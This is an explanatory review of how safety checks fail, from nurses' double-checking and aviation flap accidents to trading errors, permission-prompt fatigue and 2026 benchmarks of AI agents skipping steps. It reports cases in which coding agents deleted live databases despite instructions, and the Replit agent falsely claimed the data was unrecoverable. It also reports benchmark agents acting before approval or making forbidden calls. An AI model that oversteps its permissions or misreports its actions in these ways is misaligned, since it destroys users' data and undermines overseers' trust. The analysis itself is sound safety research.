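Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed how nurses double-checked medication on nine wards of a children's hospital. They watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, 3,563 of which required a double check under hospital policy. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the dose with the patient's records to find errors.

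| Check carried out where policy required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Compliance was excellent by the hospital's own standard. Where policy required double-checking, it had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.65 to 1.21). The interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit, partly because so few doses went without a full check. Only 36 of the checks were independent, which is far too few to test whether independence would have helped.

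Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it. Errors were less likely with these voluntary checks (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95), and the errors that did occur were potentially less harmful. Perhaps nurses pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make. More careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for a second opinion, in which case their care would explain some of the difference. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses checked.

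Nurses don't always agree on what a second signature means. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* compares policies at 16 English hospital trusts. One trust intended the second person to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses there thought they were confirming only the contents of the bag or syringe. A form could therefore have two signatures even if nobody had checked the pump a second time.

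*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have corrected when they double-checked the drug, but that still reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the incorrect step together and didn't notice the mistake. Because they had done the check, a rule requiring it would not have prevented these 14 errors.

A randomised trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested how well double checking works when nurses follow the recommended method. In 41 simulations, pairs of nurses prepared and gave medicines with planted errors. They found 66.3% of the errors when checking alone and 77.7% when using an independent double check.

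The gain is real but small, given that it takes a second nurse. If two nurses each found 66.3% of errors and their misses were independent, together they would find 88.6% (1 − 0.337²). Assuming the first nurse worked as well in a pair as alone, the second found only about a third of the errors the first missed. Some errors are presumably hard for anyone to see, so both nurses tend to miss them.

Nurses with under five years' experience found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means making less effort in a group than alone. For these nurses, the single check found 73.0% of errors and the double check 67.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. For experienced nurses, the single check found 63.2% and the double check 82.5%. The double check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

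A hospital that responds to an error by requiring another signature may therefore gain very little. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a free colleague already keep nurses from checking properly, and another signature adds to their work.

### Barcode scanning

A barcode system replaces the second nurse's judgement with a computer check. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the drug, and the computer compares both with the doctor's order and warns of a mismatch. What the nurse expects the drug to be can't bias this check, though it might bias a colleague who heard her say it.

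Eric Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, observed about 14,000 doses at a Boston hospital as it introduced scanners. Excluding timing errors, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses without the system and 6.8% with it, a reduction of 41%. Errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The hospital did not randomise the units, and the scanners came with an electronic medication record that also removed errors in copying orders, so the improvement was not due to scanning alone. It is still much larger than any improvement seen in the observations of double-checking.

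The scanner only compares the drug with the order, so if the doctor has ordered the wrong drug, the scanner will confirm it. A second nurse who knows the patient might question the order, and hospitals may do better to save her time for judgements of that kind. Most of these systems also warn the nurse but leave the decision to her, so their value depends on whether nurses take the warnings seriously.

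### Approving without reading

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts they saw when prescribing. Many of these overrides were probably right, because a doctor may already know that two drugs interact and be monitoring the patient. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show that clinicians have stopped reading the alerts.

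Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed participants computer security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning. It dropped less if the warning changed appearance between showings. People seem to look less closely almost at once, well before they could have decided that the warnings were useless. However, a brain scan doesn't show what someone would do about a warning at work.

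AI coding agents have made confirmation prompts a much larger part of some people's working day. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by the AI company Anthropic, says that its coding agent Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

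More recently, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. This difference is weak evidence that people aren't reading the commands, because most commands are routine, while people have opinions about plans.

Anthropic's experiment gives much stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

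The decline looks like habituation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Five in six testers approved a dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, so repeated prompting explains only a small part of the failure. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts from other software. They had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and a developer working on a real database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was replacing the prompts with an automated check.

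That check, a classifier that reviews each tool call, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The human testers would have added little to it. They refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, where a second check would have been most useful. Stopping a command whenever either the classifier or the tester objected would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

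### Why false alarms teach approval, and what helps

Reading a confirmation prompt takes time and changes the outcome only when the action is wrong. If nearly every prompt concerns a harmless command, someone who reads them all gets the same result day after day as someone who always clicks "yes", but takes longer. Approving then becomes a strong habit. A bad approval may also cause no visible damage for weeks, so the person who gave it gets no correction.

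Confirmation prompts tend to look alike. A request to list the files in a folder may appear in the same box, with the same button, as a request to delete them. Similarly, a long list of warnings can mix a serious one with many that don't matter. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode such a list before an enormous mistaken order went out.

Many users avoid the interruptions by turning off the check. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A check that annoys users enough that they turn it off can leave them with less protection than a less demanding one would.

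The most direct remedy is to ask less often. Reading a file needs no approval, and a developer can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands can't reach anything valuable. The developer can then keep confirmation prompts for write actions that are hard to reverse. If an action is never acceptable, a gate should block it, since asking only creates a chance that someone will approve it by mistake.

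The wording and timing of a confirmation prompt also matter. A prompt that reads "delete 40 files from the shared drive, with no backup" gives the user a reason to stop, while the bare command may mean nothing to someone who doesn't know its syntax. Some services make users type the name of whatever they are about to delete, which is harder to do without thinking than clicking a button. People seem more willing to object when they are asked to approve a plan once than when they are asked to approve its fifty commands separately. But their approval doesn't cover steps the plan leaves out, and an agent may depart from its plan halfway through.

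Having fewer prompts is not always safer, because each prompt gives someone a chance to object. Even tired testers refused one dangerous command in twenty. Removing prompts is worthwhile if a gate or sandbox covers the actions that no longer trigger one, or if people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic's classifier returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Those prompts should be rarer and more often justified than the old ones, but the experiment did not test whether people read them more carefully.

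## Accident and incident reports from automated systems

Accident reports are the best source on why a particular check failed, because investigators usually establish which step somebody left out, what should have caught the omission, and why the action went ahead anyway. They work backwards from the accident, using recordings, wreckage and interviews that often time each action to the second. Cockpit observers see hundreds of small deviations but hardly ever an accident.

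### Pan Am 799

On 26 December 1968 a Pan Am Boeing 707 carrying cargo and mail crashed just after take-off from Elmendorf Air Force Base in Alaska, killing its crew of three. Its flaps, the panels that extend from the back of the wing to give more lift at low speed, were still retracted.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1969) describes a cockpit recording in which the crew discussed the wing flaps. One of them called out "wing flaps" during the taxi checklist. The captain later told the first officer that he had raised the flaps, as Pan Am's cold-weather procedure called for, to keep ice off them. The first officer replied, "Oh, okay, let's not forget them."

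The crew now had to rely on prospective memory to set the flaps, because the checklist for the last moments before take-off did not mention them. Its final item was the gyro compass, which the flight engineer had to call several times before the pilots answered.

They were also trying to meet a deadline. Air traffic control had extended the flight's departure time six times, most recently to 6:15, and missing it would have meant a wait of about 45 minutes. The first officer was negotiating the extensions by radio, the engineer was calculating fuel, and the captain was steering along slippery taxiways behind a guide truck. The tower cleared them for take-off at 6:14:30.

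A horn did not sound, as it should have, when the pilots applied power with the flaps up. Its switch worked only once the thrust levers had moved through 42 degrees, and in very cold, dense air the engines gave enough thrust for takeoff at a lower setting. Boeing had recommended in January 1967 that airlines move the trigger point to 25 degrees. Pan Am's engineers decided that the advice did not apply to their aircraft and did not record why.

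The checklist worked when the crew ran it, but the captain then changed an item it had checked. Any check has this weakness if the system can change between the check and the action. The remedy is to check as close to the action as possible, and the NTSB recommended that airlines revise their checklists to remind crews of every critical item immediately before take-off. In May 1969 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made Boeing's change to the horn compulsory.

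### Northwest 255

On 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps retracted. Its slats, the similar panels on the front of the wing, were also retracted. The aircraft hit a light pole beyond the runway and broke up on a road, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. If the flaps and slats had been set for takeoff, it would have cleared the pole by about 600 feet.

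The Northwest crew never ran the taxi checklist, whose first item was the flaps and slats. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) describes how two experienced, well-regarded pilots could have missed it. Northwest let the first officer extend the flaps on his own, without telling the captain, once the aircraft had left the parking area. At about that time, he had to listen to a recorded airport bulletin announcing a runway change, then work out whether the aircraft was light enough for the new, shorter runway. The captain also missed a turn. By the time they had dealt with these problems, the aircraft was well past the point where the first officer normally set the flaps. The NTSB could not establish why he didn't set them, but thought habit may have convinced both pilots that he had.

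The other lists were harder to forget because each had a natural cue. Closing the cabin door prompted the before-start list, starting the last engine prompted the next list, and reaching the line at the edge of the runway prompted the before-take-off list. The taxi list had no such cue because a crew could run it at any time while taxiing.

As a safeguard against this, Northwest required the captain to call for each list by name, and if he didn't, the first officer was supposed to ask whether he was ready. In Detroit the captain called for only one of the lists, and the first officer started the others without asking. Both men were supposed to remember each checklist, but in practice this depended on the first officer, who was also the busier of the two. The NTSB suspected that both had got used to working this way with other colleagues, because neither seemed bothered by it, but it could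 not show that the habit was common at Northwest.

The take-off warning should have caught the omission. It compared the flap lever's position with the setting the crew had entered, correctly, in a small computer. But the warning had no electrical power. Investigators traced the loss to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat but could not tell whether somebody had pulled it, it had tripped unnoticed, or it looked closed but wasn't conducting.

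The before-start checklist included an inspection of the circuit breakers, which took about two seconds on the recording. A longer look might have revealed a tripped breaker, but not one that tripped later or that only looked closed. The warning unit also had a fault light, which came on for a fault inside the unit but not when its power supply failed.

A warning that doesn't work is worse than none if people rely on it. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*, an account of the accident and its consequences, notes that the silence reinforced the crew's belief that the aircraft was ready. The one clue during the take-off run was that the automatic throttle would not engage at first, because the crew had also skipped the item on the taxi list that set it up. They fixed the throttle before the aircraft reached 100 knots and continued the take-off.

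The flight recorder and the damage to the wing showed that the flaps had not been extended, but two other Northwest pilots, watching from aircraft on the ground, told investigators that they had been. It was twilight, and the pilots had presumably seen extended flaps on every departing jet for years, so they may have seen what they expected to see.

The NTSB asked the FAA to make the fault light come on when the warning lost power. The FAA instead set out to reduce false alarms. Crews who taxied on one engine often pushed its throttle far enough forward to set off the warning, and some pulled the breaker to silence it. In March 1990 the FAA ordered a change so that the warning would sound only when both throttles moved forward. It reasoned that crews would then have no motive to disable the warning, and the NTSB accepted this. There is no sign that false alarms caused this accident, since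 the recording contains none in the half hour before it.

During the investigation, an expert witness told the NTSB he knew of no studies on how to design a checklist, so the NTSB asked the FAA to form a group to study the question. The NTSB later named Degani and Wiener's 1990 report for NASA as one of two studies that could be a foundation for this work.

### The take-offs that nobody investigates

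The FAA lists other flights that tried to take off with the flaps or slats in the wrong position.

| Flight | What happened to the checklist | Take-off warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pan Am 799, Anchorage, 1968 | Crew called out the flaps, then raised them and forgot | Silent in cold weather |
| Lufthansa 540, Nairobi, 1974 | Crew did not complete it satisfactorily | None for this fault |
| Northwest 255, Detroit, 1987 | Crew never ran the taxi list | No power |
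| Delta 1141, Dallas, 1988 | Crew gave the correct answer for the flaps without setting them | Failed |
| LAPA 3142, Buenos Aires, 1999 | Crew did not set the flaps | Sounded, and the crew continued |
| Mandala 091, Medan, 2005 | Crew carried it out improperly | Not heard on the recording |
| MAP Jet, Lanzarote, 2007 | Crew left out the flaps and the test of the warning | Disabled by an open circuit breaker |
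| Spanair 5022, Madrid, 2008 | Mistakes and omissions after interruptions | Failed for unknown reasons |

The MAP Jet aircraft rolled more than 60 degrees to one side and 60 to the other, but the crew recovered and landed safely. Fourteen months later the Spanair aircraft, from the same family, crashed in Madrid and killed 154 people. The changes that followed the Detroit accident did not end this kind of error.

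The failures in the table don't show how often take-off warnings work, because a crew that hears the warning, stops and sets the flaps doesn't have an accident and usually won't appear on a list like this one. Suppose that crews reach the runway with the flaps up 1,000 times, and the warning stops either 990 of those take-offs or only 500. In both cases, the warning failed in every take-off that went ahead, so someone who reads only the accident reports sees a failure rate of 100%.

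Case reports therefore can't show how often a check works, whether it is a cockpit horn or a rule in an AI agent's instructions. But a single report can show that a check can fail in a particular way. The LAPA accident shows that a crew may continue despite a working alarm. Every system in the table only gave a warning, so the aircraft could take off whether or not the warning sounded.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

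On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a technician left one server out of a software update. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

The program that sent orders to the stock exchanges ran on eight servers. From 27 July the technician copied new code to them in stages but missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. The switch now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

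Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg. When Power Peg ran again, it no longer stopped once an order was filled. In 45 minutes it made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

A technician failed to copy one file to one server, and nobody checked the work. Knight did not have a second technician review the update and had no written procedure requiring a review. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have found the missed server and averted the losses. This judgement is convincing, even allowing for hindsight, because anyone who compared the code on the eight servers would have seen that one was different. Merely asking the technician whether he had finished would probably not have exposed the error, since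 he would likely have said yes.

Knight's staff also missed warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the order router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent orders, so the limit couldn't block anything. Knight relied on a person watching a screen to notice problems, and the screen didn't display the limits, so that person had to know them already. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together, which is more than 3,000 times the account's limit. A control that could block outgoing orders could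 have stopped the trading much earlier, even if nobody knew that a server was out of date.

While the orders kept flowing, the staff tried to repair the system without a written incident procedure. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made matters worse because incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers as well. The crisis checklists that helped surgical teams in simulations were written for rare emergencies of this kind. In the SEC's view, Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

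In an earlier failure, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by restricting the system involved and adding an item about test data to its disaster recovery checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only "the exact problem at hand" without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Checklists often grow by gaining an item after each accident, but this does little to prevent the next accident if it has a different cause.

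Knight's sign-offs also failed. Regulations required its chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with the market access rules. The document he signed in March 2012 said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. He did not notice this drafting error, and eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar one.

Knight paid a fine of $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, responded to incidents, and linked its capital limits to the orders it sent.

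### Amazon's and Citigroup's missing blocks

A gate may matter even more for a wrong command, which a person can give while following the procedure, than for an omission such as missing a server. On 28 February 2017, an Amazon engineer was following established instructions to take a few servers out of S3, the company's online storage service. The engineer mistyped part of the command and removed far more servers than intended. Two essential parts of S3 had to restart completely, and many websites that relied on it were disrupted for about four hours.

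In its public summary of the outage, Amazon said it had changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any command that would leave part of the system below its minimum capacity. The summary did not propose that engineers read their commands more carefully. The capacity limit works whether the cause is a typing error, a misunderstanding or a bad instruction, and the slower removal gives people time to notice a mistake that the limit allows.

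In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London tried to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority published their findings in 2024. Some of the bank's controls were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and these stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that sells shares gradually through the day. It had sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

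The trader had also received a pop-up with 711 warnings and could dismiss all of them without scrolling through the list. The existing blocks worked, but none rejected the whole order based on its total value. That value was more than 7,000 times too large, and checking it would have been far better than checking hundreds of individual lines. The regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million.

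The Citigroup case is unusually informative because investigators also recorded the part of the action that was stopped. We still can't tell from it how many mistaken orders the pop-up had prevented on other days.

### AI agents that deleted databases

Reports about AI agents are much weaker evidence. No official investigator has the equivalent of a cockpit recording to examine. The first account usually comes from an angry customer, and the companies involved have commercial reasons to slant their own accounts.

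In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it in writing to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. The check was an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent still had the access it needed to disobey that instruction.

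Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not change anything. Both changes limit what the agent can do, whether or not it follows instructions.

A similar accident happened to PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups with one call to Railway, which hosted both. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blaming an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards.

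Techzine gives more of the sequence, again from Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to solve this by itself, using an access token (a digital key) that was intended for a limited purpose but gave wide powers over the company's Railway account. Its command deleted a storage volume that also held the backups. Railway's system did not require confirmation.

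Deleting the volume was an error of commission, but the agent had already made an error of omission by not establishing what the volume contained or asking anyone first. Neither the written safety rules nor any other safeguard stopped it. Several ordinary measures could have prevented the deletion or reduced the harm. A token limited to its intended purpose would have made the call fail, a backup stored elsewhere would have made the deletion much less serious, and a delay before Railway destroyed the data would have given PocketOS time to cancel.

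A confirmation step is less certain to have helped. Having to type the name of the volume would slow a person down, but an agent that can read the name can type it in its next call. The confirmation therefore has to come from somewhere the agent can't reach. If it comes from a person, that person may approve without reading, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

How much data PocketOS lost is uncertain. Its customers were missing reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars. Techzine reported that the latest restore point was months old, and that staff had to reconstruct bookings by hand and could not fully recover the data from the past few months. This account also seems to rest on Crane, who had said publicly that he had contacted lawyers and had an interest in stressing Railway's part in the loss. Early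 reports of permanent loss can be wrong, as the Replit case shows. The reported design faults are more credible than the reported extent of the damage, because a single call could hardly have destroyed both the data and the backups without them.

Some later stories have even less evidence behind them. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's project in 103 seconds. The source was a Reddit post that its writer had since removed. The numbers are precise, but without a log of the agent's commands and the permissions it had, nobody can tell which check failed or whether there was one.

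### What an agent's confession is worth

Both deletions became famous partly because the agents seemed to confess. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. According to Techzine, the PocketOS agent also said it had acted on unverified assumptions and without understanding the consequences well enough.

When someone asks a language model why it broke the rules, it generates a likely answer based on the conversation so far. That conversation contains the rules, the record of the deletion and an accusing question, so an apology that lists the broken rules is an obvious continuation. The model would probably write something similar if a fault in the harness had deleted the data. Its answer may happen to be correct, but the model isn't recalling what it was thinking.

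The Replit agent falsely claimed that the data could not be restored, which suggests that such statements are weak evidence even on points that are easy to check. Pilots' memories are fallible too, but when the NTSB rejected the testimony of two pilots who were sure about the flaps in Detroit, it had a flight recorder to check them against. For an agent, the equivalent is the harness's log, which records each command, the information the agent had received before it, and the other system's reply.

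Such a log could show whether the PocketOS agent looked up the volume before deleting it. A gate that requires the look-up would help prevent a repeat if the agent had skipped that step, but an agent that looked and misread the result would need a different remedy.

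## Benchmark tests of whether AI agents leave out required steps

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers can run an agent on the same tasks many times and record every tool call, so they can measure how often it skips a required step. Reports of deleted databases don't provide that rate. In benchmarks from 2026, agents very often left out required steps, especially look-ups before a write action. They also acted at the wrong moment, which a plain list of steps does little to correct.

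### Two ways to detect an omission

A benchmark can check for omissions in the final state of a database or in the log of tool calls. Suppose an airline's agent must look up the fare rules before it cancels a ticket. If it skips the look-up but the rules happen to allow the cancellation, the database ends up correct, and a scorer that compares only databases gives full marks. A scorer that checks the log detects the missing look-up. But log checks can be too strict, because an agent may get the same information through a call that the scorer isn't set up to accept. Like a gate, they also can't show whether the agent understood what it read.

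Several later experiments use τ²-bench (Barres and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent follows a written policy while serving a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks and classes τ²-bench as fully reproducible, but notes that it doesn't grade the steps an agent takes. SOP-Bench (Nandi and colleagues, 2025) gives agents standard operating procedures (SOPs) modelled on those in industry, and *MANTRA* lists it among the benchmarks that do examine the steps.

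Agents are inconsistent, so one run is a poor guide to reliability. The measure pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k repeated runs. For example, one agent might have a 90% chance of completing any task on each run, while another always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both succeed in 90% of single runs, but pass^5 is 59% (0.9⁵) for the first agent and 90% for the second.

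Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, they calculate the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k), and average it over the tasks. For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so that task contributes 0.6 to the average for pass^2.

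### Skipped look-ups

MANTRA turns written manuals into tests. GPT-5.4, a language model, writes a task and a set of checks on the log, such as "this call must occur" or "this call must come before that one". It separately writes a formal model of the same rules. A solver then searches for sequences of calls on which the checks and the formal model give different results, and each mismatch prompts a repair. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 passed this process and a final inspection by the researchers. They cover six manuals, including an airline cabin-safety guide, the three τ²-bench policies and a doctor's instructions from a video game.

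Anand and colleagues ran six models on every task five times and sorted the 10,895 failed checks by cause.

| Why the check failed | Share of failed checks |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent never made a call that an ordering rule depended on | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent took none of several permitted alternatives | 1% |

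Missing calls account for about three-quarters of the failures, but this overstates the number of separate omissions. In one cabin-safety task, the agent has to notify the captain about an unruly passenger, and do so before two other steps. An agent that never notifies the captain fails three checks. The scorer also counts a call with the wrong details as missing, although that is an error of commission. Some checks may also be wrong. In one published case, the manual's treatment for radiation poisoning is a medicine, but the check requires bed rest.

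These flaws don't explain why the missing calls were so often look-ups. The most common missing look-ups were for a product's details (615 failures) and for whether an item was in stock (449). Anand and colleagues also counted how often an agent took a write action before looking anything up. Across five of the models, this happened in 35% to 66% of attempts at the cabin-safety tasks, but in no more than 8.4% of attempts at the shop tasks.

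The low figure for the shop leaves out many partial omissions. Gemma 4, a small model from Google, never made a change before looking something up in the shop tasks, yet it failed 71% of its attempts. In one task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. The strongest model, Qwen3.6, made six look-ups and correctly left the order alone in all five runs. Gemma 4 and an older Qwen model looked up the order and immediately tried to change it in every run. That look-up presumably showed the order's status, so the two models may have had the information and not used it. A gate that required only this look-up would not have stopped them.

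Agents often made forbidden calls because they had skipped a required check. For example, one ordered new equipment without checking whether it was already in stock. Agents made other forbidden calls because they gave up too soon. In the τ²-bench policies, the most common forbidden call was transferring the customer to a human when the agent should have handled the request itself.

The results also varied from run to run. OpenAI's GPT-OSS passed 41.8% of single attempts at the shop tasks but passed all five attempts on only 19.3% of the tasks. It evidently could carry out many procedures only some of the time, much like a person who knows a step but sometimes leaves it out.

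### Following a procedure in coding work

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) graded both the result and the procedure when AI agents did programming work. Each agent worked through 16 scenarios twice, once with a neutral simulated user and once with a rude one. Automated checks examined the result, for example by running the software's tests. GPT-5.4 also read each full session and scored how well the agent had followed instructions, including required steps and their order. Explyt, the company behind the benchmark, makes its own coding agent.

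| Model and harness | Final checks passed | Instruction score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Explyt | 81.2% | 75 |
| GPT-5.5, Explyt | 75.0% | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 90.6% | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Explyt | 87.5% | 53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Explyt | 71.9% | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Explyt | 87.5% | 50 |

The instruction score is a judge's rating, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that the agent skipped half the steps. The agents rank very differently on pass rate and instruction score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest pass rate of any agent tested but only a middling instruction score, which checking the finished code alone would not have revealed.

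According to the written reviews, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview "skipped or merged steps" and edited files before the user had approved the change. DeepSeek V4 Flash ignored required pauses more often than V4 Pro did, but it completed more work in the time allowed. GPT-5.5 was often better than Opus 4.7 at keeping to step boundaries and waiting for confirmation, while Opus was better at achieving what the user wanted. An agent can evidently follow the form of a procedure without getting its benefit, as surgical teams do when they read out a checklist without checking anything.

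These judgements are less dependable than MANTRA's log checks. When Podivilov and colleagues had two models judge the same pairs of sessions, the judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons, and each tended to favour models from its own family. The researchers have not yet formally compared the judges with human reviewers.

### Acting at the right time

In MANTRA and AgentLens, agents mostly use the procedures immediately. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether agents remember to act later. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any of its other tasks is due. The week includes 81 of these other tasks, such as sending an e-mail at 11:50 or filling in a form once a website has posted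 it. Some cues appear only if the agent checks the clock, its e-mail or one of nine other sources.

At every step, a menu shows the possible actions mixed with decoys. The agent therefore has to know when an action is due, but it doesn't have to recall the action itself, as a person with no reminder would have to.

The main score, called F1, penalises both forgetting and acting at the wrong time:

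**F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)**

TP is the number of due tasks the agent performs on time, FP is the number of actions it performs that weren't due, and FN is the number of due tasks it doesn't perform on time. If three tasks are due and the agent performs one of them on time plus one decoy, F1 is 2 / (2 + 1 + 2), or 40%.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, each with several kinds of support. The table shows the combined results for all eight, which had 648 due tasks in total. The counts of tasks done on time are calculated from the published F1 scores and false alarms.

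| Support given to the agent | Due tasks done on time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 358 (55%) | 199 |
| A to-do list that the agent keeps | about 358 (55%) | 134 |
| Periodic reminders that the agent can switch on | about 398 (61%) | 178 |
| Automatic reminders every hour | about 378 (58%) | 422 |
| Automatic reminders every half-hour | about 394 (61%) | 489 |
| Three specialist agents and a coordinator | about 274 (42%) | 273 |

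The to-do list reduced false alarms but did not get more tasks done. This isn't a fair test of a full checklist, because the list could hold only five items and an average day had nearly twelve tasks. Automatic half-hourly reminders to check its sources led the agent to take about 36 more timely actions but also raise 290 more false alarms. Optional reminders did much better. However, each model went through the same week only once with each kind of support, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

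Agents were worst at tasks that required them to look for a cue. When the cue was in a source other than the clock, they acted on time in at most 16.7% of cases, regardless of the support they had. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked for a notice from the library. Without support, the eight models also missed more than half of the tasks they had learned about on an earlier day.

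In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a later system on PM-Bench. The system keeps a record of each unfinished intention and the instruction behind it. Before acting on an intention, it judges from the current situation whether to act, wait or seek more information. It removes one-off tasks once the agent has done them.

With this system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed 57 of the 81 tasks on time, up from 35, and its false alarms fell from 18 to 8. F1 rose from 52% to 76%. Part of this gain may come from feedback, because the system received the scorer's verdict after each simulated day and rival memory systems did not. But three other models used the system on PM-Bench without feedback and still scored 22 to 29 points higher than with no memory system.

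Its advantage over the best alternative is much smaller. In repeated tests without feedback, Bei and colleagues found an average lead of 1.94 points, and with one model, GLM-4.7, an alternative scored higher. They also disabled parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Discarding all unfinished intentions at each new event lowered the score by only about two points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, removing the links to the original instructions lowered the score by more than eight points and more than doubled false alarms. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from judging whether a task is due rather than from storing the list of tasks.

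### Knowing a fact without using it

A model can also have the relevant fact in its context but fail to act on it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in conversations without tools. In a typical case, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says he has arrived. The model should remind him about the cello without being asked. In a matched version, the problem has already been solved, and the model should not mention it.

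| Model | Gave a needed reminder | Gave it when the user also made another request | Stayed silent when no reminder was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
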